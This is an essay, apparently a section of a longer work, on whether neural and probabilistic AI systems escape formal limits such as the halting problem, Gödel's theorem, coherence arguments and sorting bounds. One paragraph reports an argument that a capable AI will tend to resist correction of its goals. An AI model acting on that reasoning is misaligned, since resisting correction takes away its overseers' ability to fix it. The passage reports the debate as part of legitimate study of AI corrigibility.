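# Do neural and probabilistic systems escape the formal limits on intelligence?

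## The claim of exemption and how to test it

Twentieth-century mathematicians proved that some tasks are impossible for any system of a given kind. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if such a system is strong enough for arithmetic and consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no step-by-step procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if it were maximising the average of a single numerical score. Later writers argued that an agent who breaks such axioms exposes itself to guaranteed loss. Results like these are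 *formal limits*, meaning proved statements that no system meeting stated assumptions can do a particular thing, or can do it without a particular drawback.

Many early AI programs consisted of rules that people wrote by hand, and they looked much like the objects these theorems describe. Most AI today consists of *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data or reward. Some people therefore make the *exemption claim*, that formal limits do not apply to learned systems because such systems are neither formal systems nor rational agents.

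### The systems and the theory

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as a stretch of text, is represented as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this through many layers. Training sets the weights. It starts with random ones, compares the network's output with data, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this a very large number of times. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram notes that the basic structure can be simple and that researchers still do not know at a fundamental level why trained networks work.

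A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text. It outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The system is probabilistic because a program then *samples*, or picks one at random according to those probabilities. A word with probability 0.2 is picked about one time in five.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite number of internal states, an endless tape divided into cells that hold symbols, and a list of instructions for what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. A task is *computable* if some Turing machine can carry it out. Textbooks define Turing machines in several ways, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the same tasks are computable under every definition.

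In a formal system, a computer must be able to check whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules, so it can also check any finished proof.

In the theory of choice, each outcome has a number called its utility, and the expected utility of an option is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and a dry walk without an umbrella has a utility of 10, a soaking 0, and a walk with an umbrella 8 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has 8, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes it. In these theorems, a rational agent has consistent beliefs and preferences and always maximises expected utility.

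### The claim as an argument

Set out in full, the exemption claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The formal limits are theorems about formal systems or about rational agents.
2. A learned system is neither a formal system nor a rational agent.
3. Therefore the formal limits do not bind learned systems.

Few people assert all three lines, but several come close. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask (2026) compares training a network to the growth of a tradition, in which practices survive because the people who followed them did well, not because anyone could justify them. AI of this kind, Trask writes, "gets smart by giving up on proof". Trask is describing how knowledge gets into the weights and draws no conclusion about any theorem, so the exemption claim requires a further step. The biologist Michael Levin,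 in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, warns against seeing "the limits of reality in the limits of our formal models". Levin applies this warning to everything from cells to simple algorithms, so he gives neural networks no special standing.

The claim is sharper in arguments about rational agents. In 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, reproduced arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that a capable AI will tend to resist correction, because letting others change its goals is a poor way to achieve them. One commenter answered that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms "don't describe well humans, states or corporations", and describe LLMs no better. One reason the commenter gave was that computation takes resources, and the theory's ideal agent would need more computation than the universe could supply.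 Another forum post, *why corrigibility matters if it matters at all*, treats the whole puzzle as purely theoretical because rationality "never goes all the way down" in organisms or AIs.

The defenders of the axioms in that LessWrong discussion did not deny the misfit. One of them called the axioms the best available theory of rational agents and compared them to Newton's theory of gravity, whose gaps do not entitle anyone to discard whichever predictions they dislike. The reply was that physicists know where Newton's theory holds, while nobody has a comparable rule for expected utility. This reply seems stronger, but it supports only caution about predictions from the axioms, not the conclusion that the axioms are irrelevant to AI.

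A system without a written goal may still be a rational agent in the relevant sense. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that, under the representation theorems of decision theory, behaviour satisfies the axioms if and only if some well-defined objective would account for it. The theorems are about patterns of choice, so a researcher can test Premise 2 in this respect by giving a language model invented choice problems and checking its answers against the axioms, without looking for a goal inside the model.

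Premise 1 generalises over a large and mixed collection of theorems, and it is false of some of them. The opposite generalisation is also too broad. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) says that LLMs stay within the computable functions and "therefore share the undecidability and incompleteness theorems" that constrain formal systems. Undecidability does follow from computability, but incompleteness requires more, because Gödel's theorem is about consistent systems of axioms. A chatbot that asserts a statement and later asserts its negation is not obviously such a system.

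Even if both premises are true of a particular theorem, it follows only that the theorem does not apply to the learned system. The system may still be unable to do the task, either because another theorem applies or because the task is hard.

### Three kinds of limit

The theorems differ most in how much they assume. Some apply to every computation, because they assume only that the system's behaviour is computable. The classic case is Turing's result on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, explains why a theorem about an imaginary machine applies so widely. Turing argued that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a mechanical, stepwise procedure can. If that thesis holds, no computing agent can compute what a Turing machine cannot, whether a programmer wrote its procedure or training produced it.

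Other limits hold only for systems with a stated property, such as never being wrong or never contradicting themselves. Gödel's theorem, for example, applies only to consistent formal systems. An inconsistent system leaves nothing undecided because it proves every statement, but this makes its proofs worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns what can be derived within a particular formal system, and corrects the common belief that Gödel found truths nobody can ever prove. A statement that cannot be proved in one system is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom.

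Expected-utility theory supplies a different kind of result, about what an agent loses if it breaks a norm. The norm is coherence, which means that the agent's preferences fit together as the theory's axioms require. An incoherent agent may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it certainly worse off. These results allow for incoherent agents, so an incoherent language model is not a counterexample. The open questions are how large the loss is and whether anyone is in a position to inflict it. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs no substantive assumptions, whereas money-pump arguments do, and that some of those assumptions may well be false.

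### Three questions, worked on sorting

Since the assumptions vary so much, one has to examine the exemption claim theorem by theorem, with three questions:

- What does the theorem assume?
- Which of those assumptions does the learned system break?
- What does breaking it cost?

Sorting a list is a good first exercise because the theorem is short and there is a real way around it. The theorem applies to a program that can learn about the items only by comparing two at a time to see which is smaller. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear-Time Sorting* (2011), a set of lecture notes, gives the standard proof that such a program needs a minimum number of comparisons. Each comparison has two possible answers, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases. A list of *n* different items can arrive in *n*! orders (*n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*), and the program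 must distinguish them all. So 2<sup>*k*</sup> must be at least *n*!, and *k* must therefore be at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!).

Three items have 6 possible orders. Two comparisons distinguish only 4 cases, so the worst case, the order that is hardest for the program, needs three. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, and fifteen comparisons distinguish only 32,768 cases. Every method that sorts only by comparing items therefore needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, which is log<sub>2</sub>(8!), about 15.3, rounded up. Lecture slides from Stanford CS161, an algorithms course, extend the bound to methods that make random choices. Averaged over those choices, such a method still needs a number of steps that grows in proportion to *n* log *n*.

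Radix sort sorts numbers without comparing any two of them. It puts each number into one of ten bins according to its last digit, gathers the bins in order, and repeats with the next digit to the left. Numbers in the same bin keep the order they already had.

| Stage | Order of the eight numbers |
|---|---|
| Start | 329, 457, 657, 839, 436, 720, 355, 218 |
| After the ones digit | 720, 355, 436, 457, 657, 218, 329, 839 |
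| After the tens digit | 218, 720, 329, 436, 839, 355, 457, 657 |
| After the hundreds digit | 218, 329, 355, 436, 457, 657, 720, 839 |

The list is in order after three passes and no comparisons. This saves little work on eight numbers, but the savings grow as the list gets longer. A comparison sort requires about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case to order a million different numbers. If they are all below a billion, radix sort can treat each as three "digits" in base 1,000 and sort them by placing every number in a bin three times.

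The theorem assumes that comparison is the only source of information about the items. Radix sort breaks that assumption by reading digits, so it works only on items that have digits, and it needs more passes for longer keys. The theorem remains true but does not apply to radix sort. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Counting Sort, Radix Sort, Lower Bounds for Sorting* says that a lower bound shows computer scientists when their work is done, at least in a given model, but that it is never really done because "we can always change the model".

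Many things people want to rank, such as documents, have no digits to sort by. In *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025) studied search engines that ask a language model which of two documents is more relevant to a query. Each call to the model takes a lot of computation, so they counted calls instead of comparisons. Earlier work favoured Heapsort, but by this measure Quicksort did better. Heapsort needs the result of one comparison before it can choose the next, while Quicksort compares many documents with a single reference document, so several comparisons can share a call. With only two comparisons per call, Quicksort needed 44 per cent fewer calls than Heapsort. This contradicts no theorem, because Quicksort still made all the same comparisons, but in fewer calls.

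The same experiment contains a more serious breach of the theorem's assumptions. Sorting assumes that the items have an order, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Wisznia and colleagues warn that LLMs can give inconsistent judgments, especially on documents of nearly equal merit. When a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the assumption fails, but this gives the system no advantage, because the program is looking for a ranking and none agrees with all the model's answers.

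Surprising behaviour does not exempt a system from the limits either. Levin says that even simple algorithms go on "side-quests" that nobody wrote into them, and Zhang (2024) gives an example in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*. Zhang had each number in a list follow its own sorting rule, without central control, and disabled some of the numbers. The lists could become temporarily less ordered to get around a defect, and when the numbers followed two different rules, those with the same rule clustered together. These findings describe how a list gets sorted, and they give no reason to think that sorting by comparison alone could take fewer comparisons than the bound requires.

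One limit assumes only computability. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that for any collection of language models that a computer could list one after another, there is a computable question-answering task on which every model in the list errs infinitely often. The proof assigns each possible question to one of the models, so that every model is assigned infinitely many questions. It then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the assigned model's reply. Because the task is constructed to make these particular models fail, the theorem doesn't show how often they err on questions that people actually ask.

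To escape the theorem, a learned system would have to do something that no Turing machine can do, just as radix sort escaped its theorem by reading digits as well as comparing. The theorem has no premise about axioms, hand-written rules or consistent preferences, so a system does not escape it by lacking them. Further training does not help, because the list can include every stage of every model's training. A model that declines to answer avoids a false statement but leaves the task undone. Apart from the random numbers it uses for sampling, a network on a digital computer only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions to stored numbers, and a Turing machine can do all of that.

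## Whether a system without written rules falls under theorems about rules

A Turing machine can carry out every step of a neural network, so in one sense the network follows rules throughout. People who claim that neural networks are exempt from the theorems can accept this. They reply that rules for multiplying and adding numbers are not rules for thinking, and that nobody gave the network any rules for thinking. Philosophers and cognitive scientists first developed this reply for human minds, before language models existed.

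### Skill without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus challenged the assumption, then held by many AI researchers, that people act intelligently by following rules of which they are unaware. He objected that someone has to judge whether a rule applies to the present situation, and if that judgment requires another rule, the same problem arises again. At some point, he argued, a person must simply see what to do. Dreyfus also pointed out that a thing can behave lawfully without following rules. Planets, for example, move as certain equations describe without solving those equations.

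In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how people acquire skills. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car and often cannot state any rule. The brothers concluded that experts have stopped using rules, but builders of AI programs supposed that experts still use them, only faster and unconsciously.

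The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) gave the idea a technical form in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. Connectionism is the attempt to model minds with neural networks. Smolensky divides the mind into two processors. The "conscious rule interpreter" follows explicit instructions, as a physics student does when working through a textbook method, and resembles an ordinary computer running a program. The "intuitive processor" handles perception, fluent speech and the hunches of experts. Smolensky proposes that it is a network whose state at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and whose knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units.

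In such a network no single unit stands for a word or an idea. Smolensky gives the example of a network that turns English verbs into their past tense. It represents "go" as a pattern across a very large number of small features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Each unit takes part in many patterns. The equations for single units are simple and exact, but the interactions between whole patterns are complicated, and an analyst can usually only approximate them. Smolensky therefore expects a complete, formal and precise description of intuition only at the level of the units, which he calls *subconceptual*. He expects a description in terms of concepts, such as "add -ed to form the past tense", to be incomplete or only approximate. John McCarthy, a founder of AI who favoured logic, responded to the article in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*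 (1987) and found a level of this kind "plausible enough to be worth exploring".

When Smolensky set out his research programme, he wrote that it was "far from clear" whether networks had the power to perform high-level cognitive tasks. Language models can now perform such tasks, but this does not show that human intuition works the same way.

None of this exempts networks from the theory of computation. Smolensky says that networks and conventional computers can simulate each other, and that it is a "nonissue" which of the two a mental program is written for. But he speculates that networks might lead to new analog computers that could compute more than Turing machines. That would depend on their using continuous quantities, not on their lacking written rules.

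### A wrong answer from correct arithmetic

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that thinking can be confused or forgetful even when the hardware beneath it works faultlessly. Chatbots are now an everyday example. A chatbot asked for 17 × 6 might write 112 instead of 102, as a child might by carrying an extra one when adding 60 and 42.

To get there, the network performed billions of multiplications and additions. A toy version of the last step, with invented numbers, shows how they can all be correct. Two units have the values 0.5 and 2, and the network uses them to score two possible answers:

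- The score for "112" is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5.
- The score for "102" is 1 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 2 = 2.9.

If these are the only candidates, the formula that language models normally use to turn scores into probabilities gives "112" about 65 per cent and "102" about 35 per cent. The program then samples "112". The chip is working correctly, and a new one would give the same answer from the same random number. The error comes from the weights, here 3, 1, 1 and 1.2, which training should have set differently. In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished between a machine's errors of functioning and its errors of conclusion.

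The program that runs the network contains exact instructions, such as "multiply these two lists of numbers together and add up the products", but no statement about 17 or 6. A logician could write out the whole run as a proof in a formal system, with the weights, the question and the random number as axioms and the rules of arithmetic as its rules. The last line would correctly state that the network outputs "112". That is a statement about the network. The claim that 17 × 6 is 112 appears nowhere in the proof, and only the chatbot asserts it. If a chatbot has beliefs at all, they show in what it asserts and how it uses its assertions, and these can be false or contradictory while every line of the proof is correct.

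### Which theorems depend on the level of description

The premise that a learned system is not a formal system is therefore ambiguous. A network's computation has an exact formal description, but the statements it outputs need not behave like the theorems of any formal system. How much this matters depends on what a given theorem is about.

Turing's theorem on the halting problem concerns which outputs a device as a whole can produce from which inputs, so it holds at every level of description. Suppose someone claims that a chatbot correctly tells, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. One observer may describe the chatbot's answers as intuition, another as patterns of activity across units, and a third as multiplications on a chip, but the answers are the same. With the chatbot's random numbers fixed in advance, a Turing machine could give those answers too. It would then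 solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do, so the claim must be false.

Gödel's theorem is about what a set of axioms can prove. To apply it to what a chatbot believes, one first has to say which statements count as its beliefs. They might be all the arithmetical statements that the chatbot would assert if asked. For the theorem to apply, these statements must be consistent and must include everything that follows logically from them. The toy network fails the first requirement because, if asked the same question ten times, it would write 112 about six or seven times and 102 the rest. Many chatbots also fail the second, because they accept some premises and then reject what follows from them.

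The exemption claim is right about this set of statements. But the chatbot gains little from it. It is free to assert a true sentence that some formal system cannot prove, and equally free to assert a false one, and its assertions carry no reliable mark of which is which. (The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines, had to answer a similar point about human error.)

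The theorem does apply to some statements the same network can produce. Suppose a second program passes on a statement only if the network has supplied a proof that a proof checker accepts. Every statement that gets through is then a theorem of the checker's formal system. If that system is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, there are arithmetical statements for which neither the statement nor its negation will ever get through, however good the network is at finding proofs.

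### The same premise used against machines

Other writers also start from the idea that minds are not formal, and conclude that machines can never match them. For example, Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that there can be no mathematical model of human dialogue, and so no program that implements one. They also hold that a machine must be able to converse to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the general intelligence of a human being. If both claims are right, AGI is impossible.

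They give several reasons why no machine could learn to converse convincingly. Human dialogue varies as much as culture does, so there could never be enough training data. Much of what speakers mean goes unsaid, so recordings do not contain it. Dialogue also doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. For instance, it lacks the *Markov property*. A process has this property when the probability of its next state depends only on its present state.

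Landgrebe and Smith later extended the argument from dialogue to the human brain and body, which they regard as a complex system that mathematics cannot fully model. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine and say that nobody can engineer a machine that rivals a crow's cognitive performance. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), keeps the same core argument.

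In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of living things. He argues that organisms have a goal of their own, to stay alive, because they build and maintain themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from outside. Organisms also live in a "large world" of mostly ill-defined problems, while an algorithm's "small world" consists of well-defined instructions and data. Jaeger lists seven ingredients of general intelligence and holds that only reasoning, problem solving and some learning can be properly formalised. The others include common sense, setting one's own goals and dealing with ambiguity. He predicts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks but will not surpass them in general intelligence, and that AGI, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory.

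The exemption claim treats a network as informal, like a mind, while Jaeger treats it as formal at every level. Both assume that a property of one level also holds at another. Jaeger writes that there are "no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct". The bits that encode the sentence "I saw her duck" are unambiguous, but the sentence has two readings, and a program can represent both and use the context to choose between them. Similarly, a chatbot can make arithmetic mistakes while running on a chip that makes none.

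This objection does not affect Jaeger's point, because his point is about where an algorithm's goals come from. It is a reason to deny that an algorithm is an agent in the biological sense, but it does not limit which outputs the algorithm can produce.

### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replied to the book at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that the claim that nobody can model a complex system may mean either that no currently known mathematics can do it or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim. They say they mean impossibility of the kind Turing proved for the halting problem, but they give no comparable proof, and their evidence concerns "any known type of mathematical model". To rule out new types, they appeal to the opinions of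 the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite in their support describes such systems as algorithmic.

Rapaport also objects that AGI does not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith expect self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it. People have to rely on partial models of the world, because anyone who attended to everything would be unable to act. Human abilities also vary, so a machine would only have to come somewhere within the human range. It could do so by producing similar behaviour without copying the brain.

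Landgrebe and Smith argue that even a partial model is bound to fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, another critique of their work, explains the mathematics behind this argument. The equations for many natural systems have no exact solution that anyone can feasibly find, and small differences in the starting conditions lead to large differences later.

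Rapaport seems to misread this passage as a remark about how long a computation would take, when it is about errors that grow. He also asks why AGI should require prediction at all, which leads to a better response. A weather model can generate three months of realistic weather even though it cannot predict whether it will rain in Vienna on a given afternoon three months from now. Likewise, a chatbot has to produce a reply that serves the conversation, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person would have said next.

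Rapaport (2026) maintains in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is still no generally accepted argument that any essential aspect of cognition is beyond computation. The lack of an impossibility proof does not show that AGI is possible, so the question remains open.

### The predictions in 2026

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about conversation has held up poorly. In 2019 they wrote that nothing close to a machine that emulates human dialogue existed, and that recent advances in machine learning had changed nothing. In January 2026 Rapaport wrote that the goal of a computer that people can talk to, and that answers their questions, "has been realized", though he added that a model which passes for intelligent in friendly conversation may still fail when an expert probes it aggressively. Landgrebe and Smith had denied that a machine could master dialogue "in its full generality", and that claim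 could still be true, but their reasons for it have held up less well. The available data turned out to be enough for convincing conversation. The missing Markov property is not an obstacle either, because a language model bases each new word on a long stretch of the preceding text, not just the last word.

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, replied to their critics that language models "do not know anything" and merely compute likely sequences of symbols. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that this is less than knowing it. The distinction may be right, but it cannot save the 2019 argument, because that argument explicitly set consciousness aside and adopted Turing's idea of judging intelligence by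 how well a machine mimics human dialogue.

Philosophers still disagree about what the behaviour shows. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points to an article in which Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues say that LLMs do.

Mathematics is a test of another of the predictions. Smith said in 2022 that machine learning can outperform people "in certain completely rule-determined confined settings", but denied that it could discover the rules of activities in an open environment. Language-model systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. An interviewee in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* cites solutions to some 50-year-old problems as an example of combining neural networks with explicit logic. Smith could reply that mathematics is rule-determined, since fixed rules settle whether a proof is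 valid. But those rules don't determine which proof to try, and mathematicians who knew them had not found one in 50 years.

The proofs also count against Rapaport's 2023 claim that programs like ChatGPT, when they seem to show insight, only find what was already in their data. The data contained no proof of an open problem, unless "in the data" covers everything that follows logically from the data.

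None of this tests the claim about crows, because a crow's abilities include finding its way, foraging and handling objects in surroundings that nobody has prepared for it. Jaeger's forecast is even harder to check. He says only that algorithms will not surpass people in general intelligence, "whatever that may mean", and he allows that they may beat people at specific tasks, so success at one more task would not refute him.

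## Randomness, real-valued weights and interaction as sources of computing power

Turing's theorem on the halting problem applies to any system whose answers a Turing machine could reproduce. A learned system can therefore escape it only through some feature that Turing machines lack. The three candidates are the partly random selection of words in language models, the real-number weights that the theory of neural networks allows, and the inputs and outputs that deployed systems exchange with the world while they run.

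### The halting problem

Some programs obviously stop and others obviously never will, but many are hard to judge. For example, a program might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if such a number exists, and Goldbach's conjecture is that none does. Anyone with a method for telling whether any given program stops could settle this conjecture and many others without proving them.

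The philosopher Ord, in *Hypercomputation*, gives a short proof that no program can provide such a method. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program, together with an input, and always determine correctly whether the program would stop on that input. A programmer could then build H into another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, entering an endless loop if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "never stops".

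When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it never will. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The proof does not depend on how H works. H could be a neural network with a trillion trained weights, as long as D can run a copy of it. For any such network, a programmer could write a program for which the network gives a wrong answer or no answer.

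A program can solve half of the halting problem by running any other program and reporting when it stops. If the other program never stops, the report never comes, and an observer cannot tell from the wait alone whether the program will stop later.

The proof is about Turing machines. Turing proposed that these machines can do any calculation a person could do by following a fixed procedure. This claim, now called the *Church–Turing thesis*, connects the proof to calculation in general. In 1936 three very different definitions of computation appeared, including Turing's, and mathematicians soon found that all three covered the same functions. The thesis is not a theorem, because "fixed procedure" is an informal idea, but Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, call it a "rare and unusually successful case" of replacing an informal concept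 with an exact one.

Ord warns that people often misunderstand the thesis, and that it does not settle what physical machines can do. Nobody has built a machine that can compute more than a Turing machine, but Ord considers this weak evidence that nobody could. So randomness, real-valued weights and interaction are worth examining.

### Randomness

A *probabilistic Turing machine* flips a fair coin at each step and uses the result to choose between two instructions. It may give different answers to the same question, so the usual requirement is that it answers every question correctly with a probability of at least 2/3. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that any function a machine with fair coin flips can compute, a deterministic machine, one without coins, can compute too.

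Three flips are enough to show why. Suppose a program flips three coins and then answers a yes-or-no question. A deterministic program can run it eight times, once for each way the coins could fall, and count the answers:

| Flips | HHH | HHT | HTH | HTT | THH | THT | TTH | TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

If the original program is right with probability at least 2/3, at least six of the eight runs must give the right answer, since five would be only 62.5 per cent. The right answer here is therefore "yes". The deterministic program always gives this answer, while the original is wrong one time in four.

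Some randomized programs have no fixed limit on the number of coin flips. A deterministic program can simulate them by working through longer and longer sequences of flips, adding up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer, and stopping when one answer's total exceeds one half.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that samples its words. If it answered every halting question correctly with a probability of at least 2/3, a deterministic program could use it to solve the halting problem. In practice, the chatbot's random numbers usually come from a deterministic program that calculates them from a starting number, so they aren't truly random.

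A program that flips a coin endlessly will almost certainly produce a sequence that no deterministic program can produce. But nobody can choose which sequence comes up, so producing it does not answer any question.

### Whether randomness saves time or memory

Running every case is correct but slow. Each extra flip doubles the number of runs, so a program with 100 flips would need about 10<sup>30</sup> runs. Randomness could therefore still save time or memory, even though it doesn't expand what can be computed.

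Researchers now know that, for very small memories, randomness reduces the memory needed by at most a constant factor. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, this is a small multiple of 20 bits, enough for a few counters and position markers but far too little to store a copy of the input. BPL is the corresponding class for programs that flip coins.

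In a typical problem for such programs, a walker on a map with *n* places moves to a random neighbouring place at each step, and the program must estimate the chance that the walker is at a particular place after *n* steps. A program that flips coins can simulate the walk many times while storing only the walker's position and a few counts. A deterministic program cannot simply go through every possible walk, because it lacks the memory to write down even one.

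On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that L = BPL, so a deterministic program can do this task, and every other task in BPL, with similarly little memory. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the result's truth "was never in serious doubt", although a community of researchers had been trying to prove it. OpenAI first published the proof without a version for the proof checker Lean but soon added one, according to the blog post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

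It is not known whether randomness lets programs solve more problems in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic programs can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the corresponding class for programs that flip coins and are right with a probability of at least 2/3. (The exact figure matters little, because the majority answer of 101 independent runs is wrong less than one time in a thousand.) Researchers widely conjecture that P = BPP, as *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes, but nobody has proved it.

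Randomness seems especially useful for checking whether two long algebraic formulas, built from additions and multiplications, are equal for all values of their variables. A program can subtract one from the other and check whether the result is always zero. Multiplying out the brackets would settle this, but 50 brackets with two terms each can produce 2<sup>50</sup> terms, about a quadrillion. Putting in random numbers and checking for zero is much quicker. If the formulas differ and their difference has degree 100, meaning that no term multiplies more than 100 variables together, random whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 give zero at most one time in 100. Two independent tries reduce the chance of a mistake to at most one in 10,000.

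*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known deterministic methods for the general version of this problem take exponential time. A proof that P = BPP would imply that a polynomial-time method exists, so whether P = BPP was still an open question when the paper was written in November 2026.

They also explain why a proof would have been a major achievement in another field. In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed that a fast deterministic test would imply at least one of two long-sought results about problems that need very large circuits. AI systems proved one of these results, VP ≠ VNP, later in November 2026. It concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says it provides no technique for dealing with the full power of computation.

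Other apparent advantages of randomness have disappeared. In June 2026 five researchers found a fast deterministic parallel method for matching two groups of people so that everyone gets a willing partner. Aaronson says in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026) that this had been a central open problem since the 1980s. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a deterministic method for choosing the links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Aaronson says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that only a randomised method had been that fast before.

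These results make P = BPP more plausible without proving it. Randomness certainly saves work in some settings, such as when a program can read only a small part of its input. Suppose a long list contains either only zeros or equal numbers of zeros and ones. If it contains ones, the chance that ten randomly picked entries include at least one of them is over 99.9 per cent. A deterministic program may have to read just over half the list, because the first half it reads could be all zeros. Systems that sample therefore have a real advantage in such settings, but only in speed.

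### Weights with unlimited precision

A *recurrent* neural network feeds its own state back into itself, so it can keep calculating for as many steps as it needs. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag worked out how what such networks can compute depends on their weights. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) summarises the results. Networks whose weights are fractions can compute the same things as Turing machines, provided the arithmetic is exact, and networks whose weights can be any real numbers can compute more than Turing machines can.

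The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. A real number can have infinitely many digits that follow no pattern, so a single weight can store an infinite string of bits. Cabessa and Strozecki write each bit as a digit in base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, or 0.859375. The network can recover them one at a time:

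- 4 × 0.859375 = 3.4375. The whole part is 3, so the first bit is 1.
- 4 × 0.4375 = 1.75. The whole part is 1, so the second bit is 0.
- 4 × 0.75 = 3. The whole part is 3, so the third bit is 1.

A few simple units can carry out each step, which needs only a multiplication, a subtraction and a test that separates small numbers from large ones. The code leaves out the digits 0 and 2, which creates a gap between numbers beginning with 1 and numbers beginning with 3, so a unit can easily distinguish them.

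If all computer programs are numbered, a string of bits can record which ones eventually stop, with the *n*th bit set to 1 if the *n*th program stops and 0 if it does not. A network with this string in one of its weights solves the halting problem by looking up the answer. But no computer could have calculated that weight, because a program that calculated its bits one by one would itself solve the halting problem. Training on a computer produces only weights that a computer can calculate.

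Whether weights add computing power therefore depends on whether they are computable, not on whether they are fractions. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, credit the mathematician Martin Davis with pointing out that irrational weights add nothing if a Turing machine can calculate them. The square root of 2 has infinitely many digits with no repeating pattern, but a short program can produce as many of them as needed.

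The same loophole appears when theorists use a separate network for each input length. Ladha and colleagues show that such a family of networks can "decide" questions that no Turing machine can. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question depends only on the input's length. For each length, either a network that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is correct, so a correct family exists. But nobody has a procedure for choosing the right network for every length, and a network's existence does not mean that training can find it.

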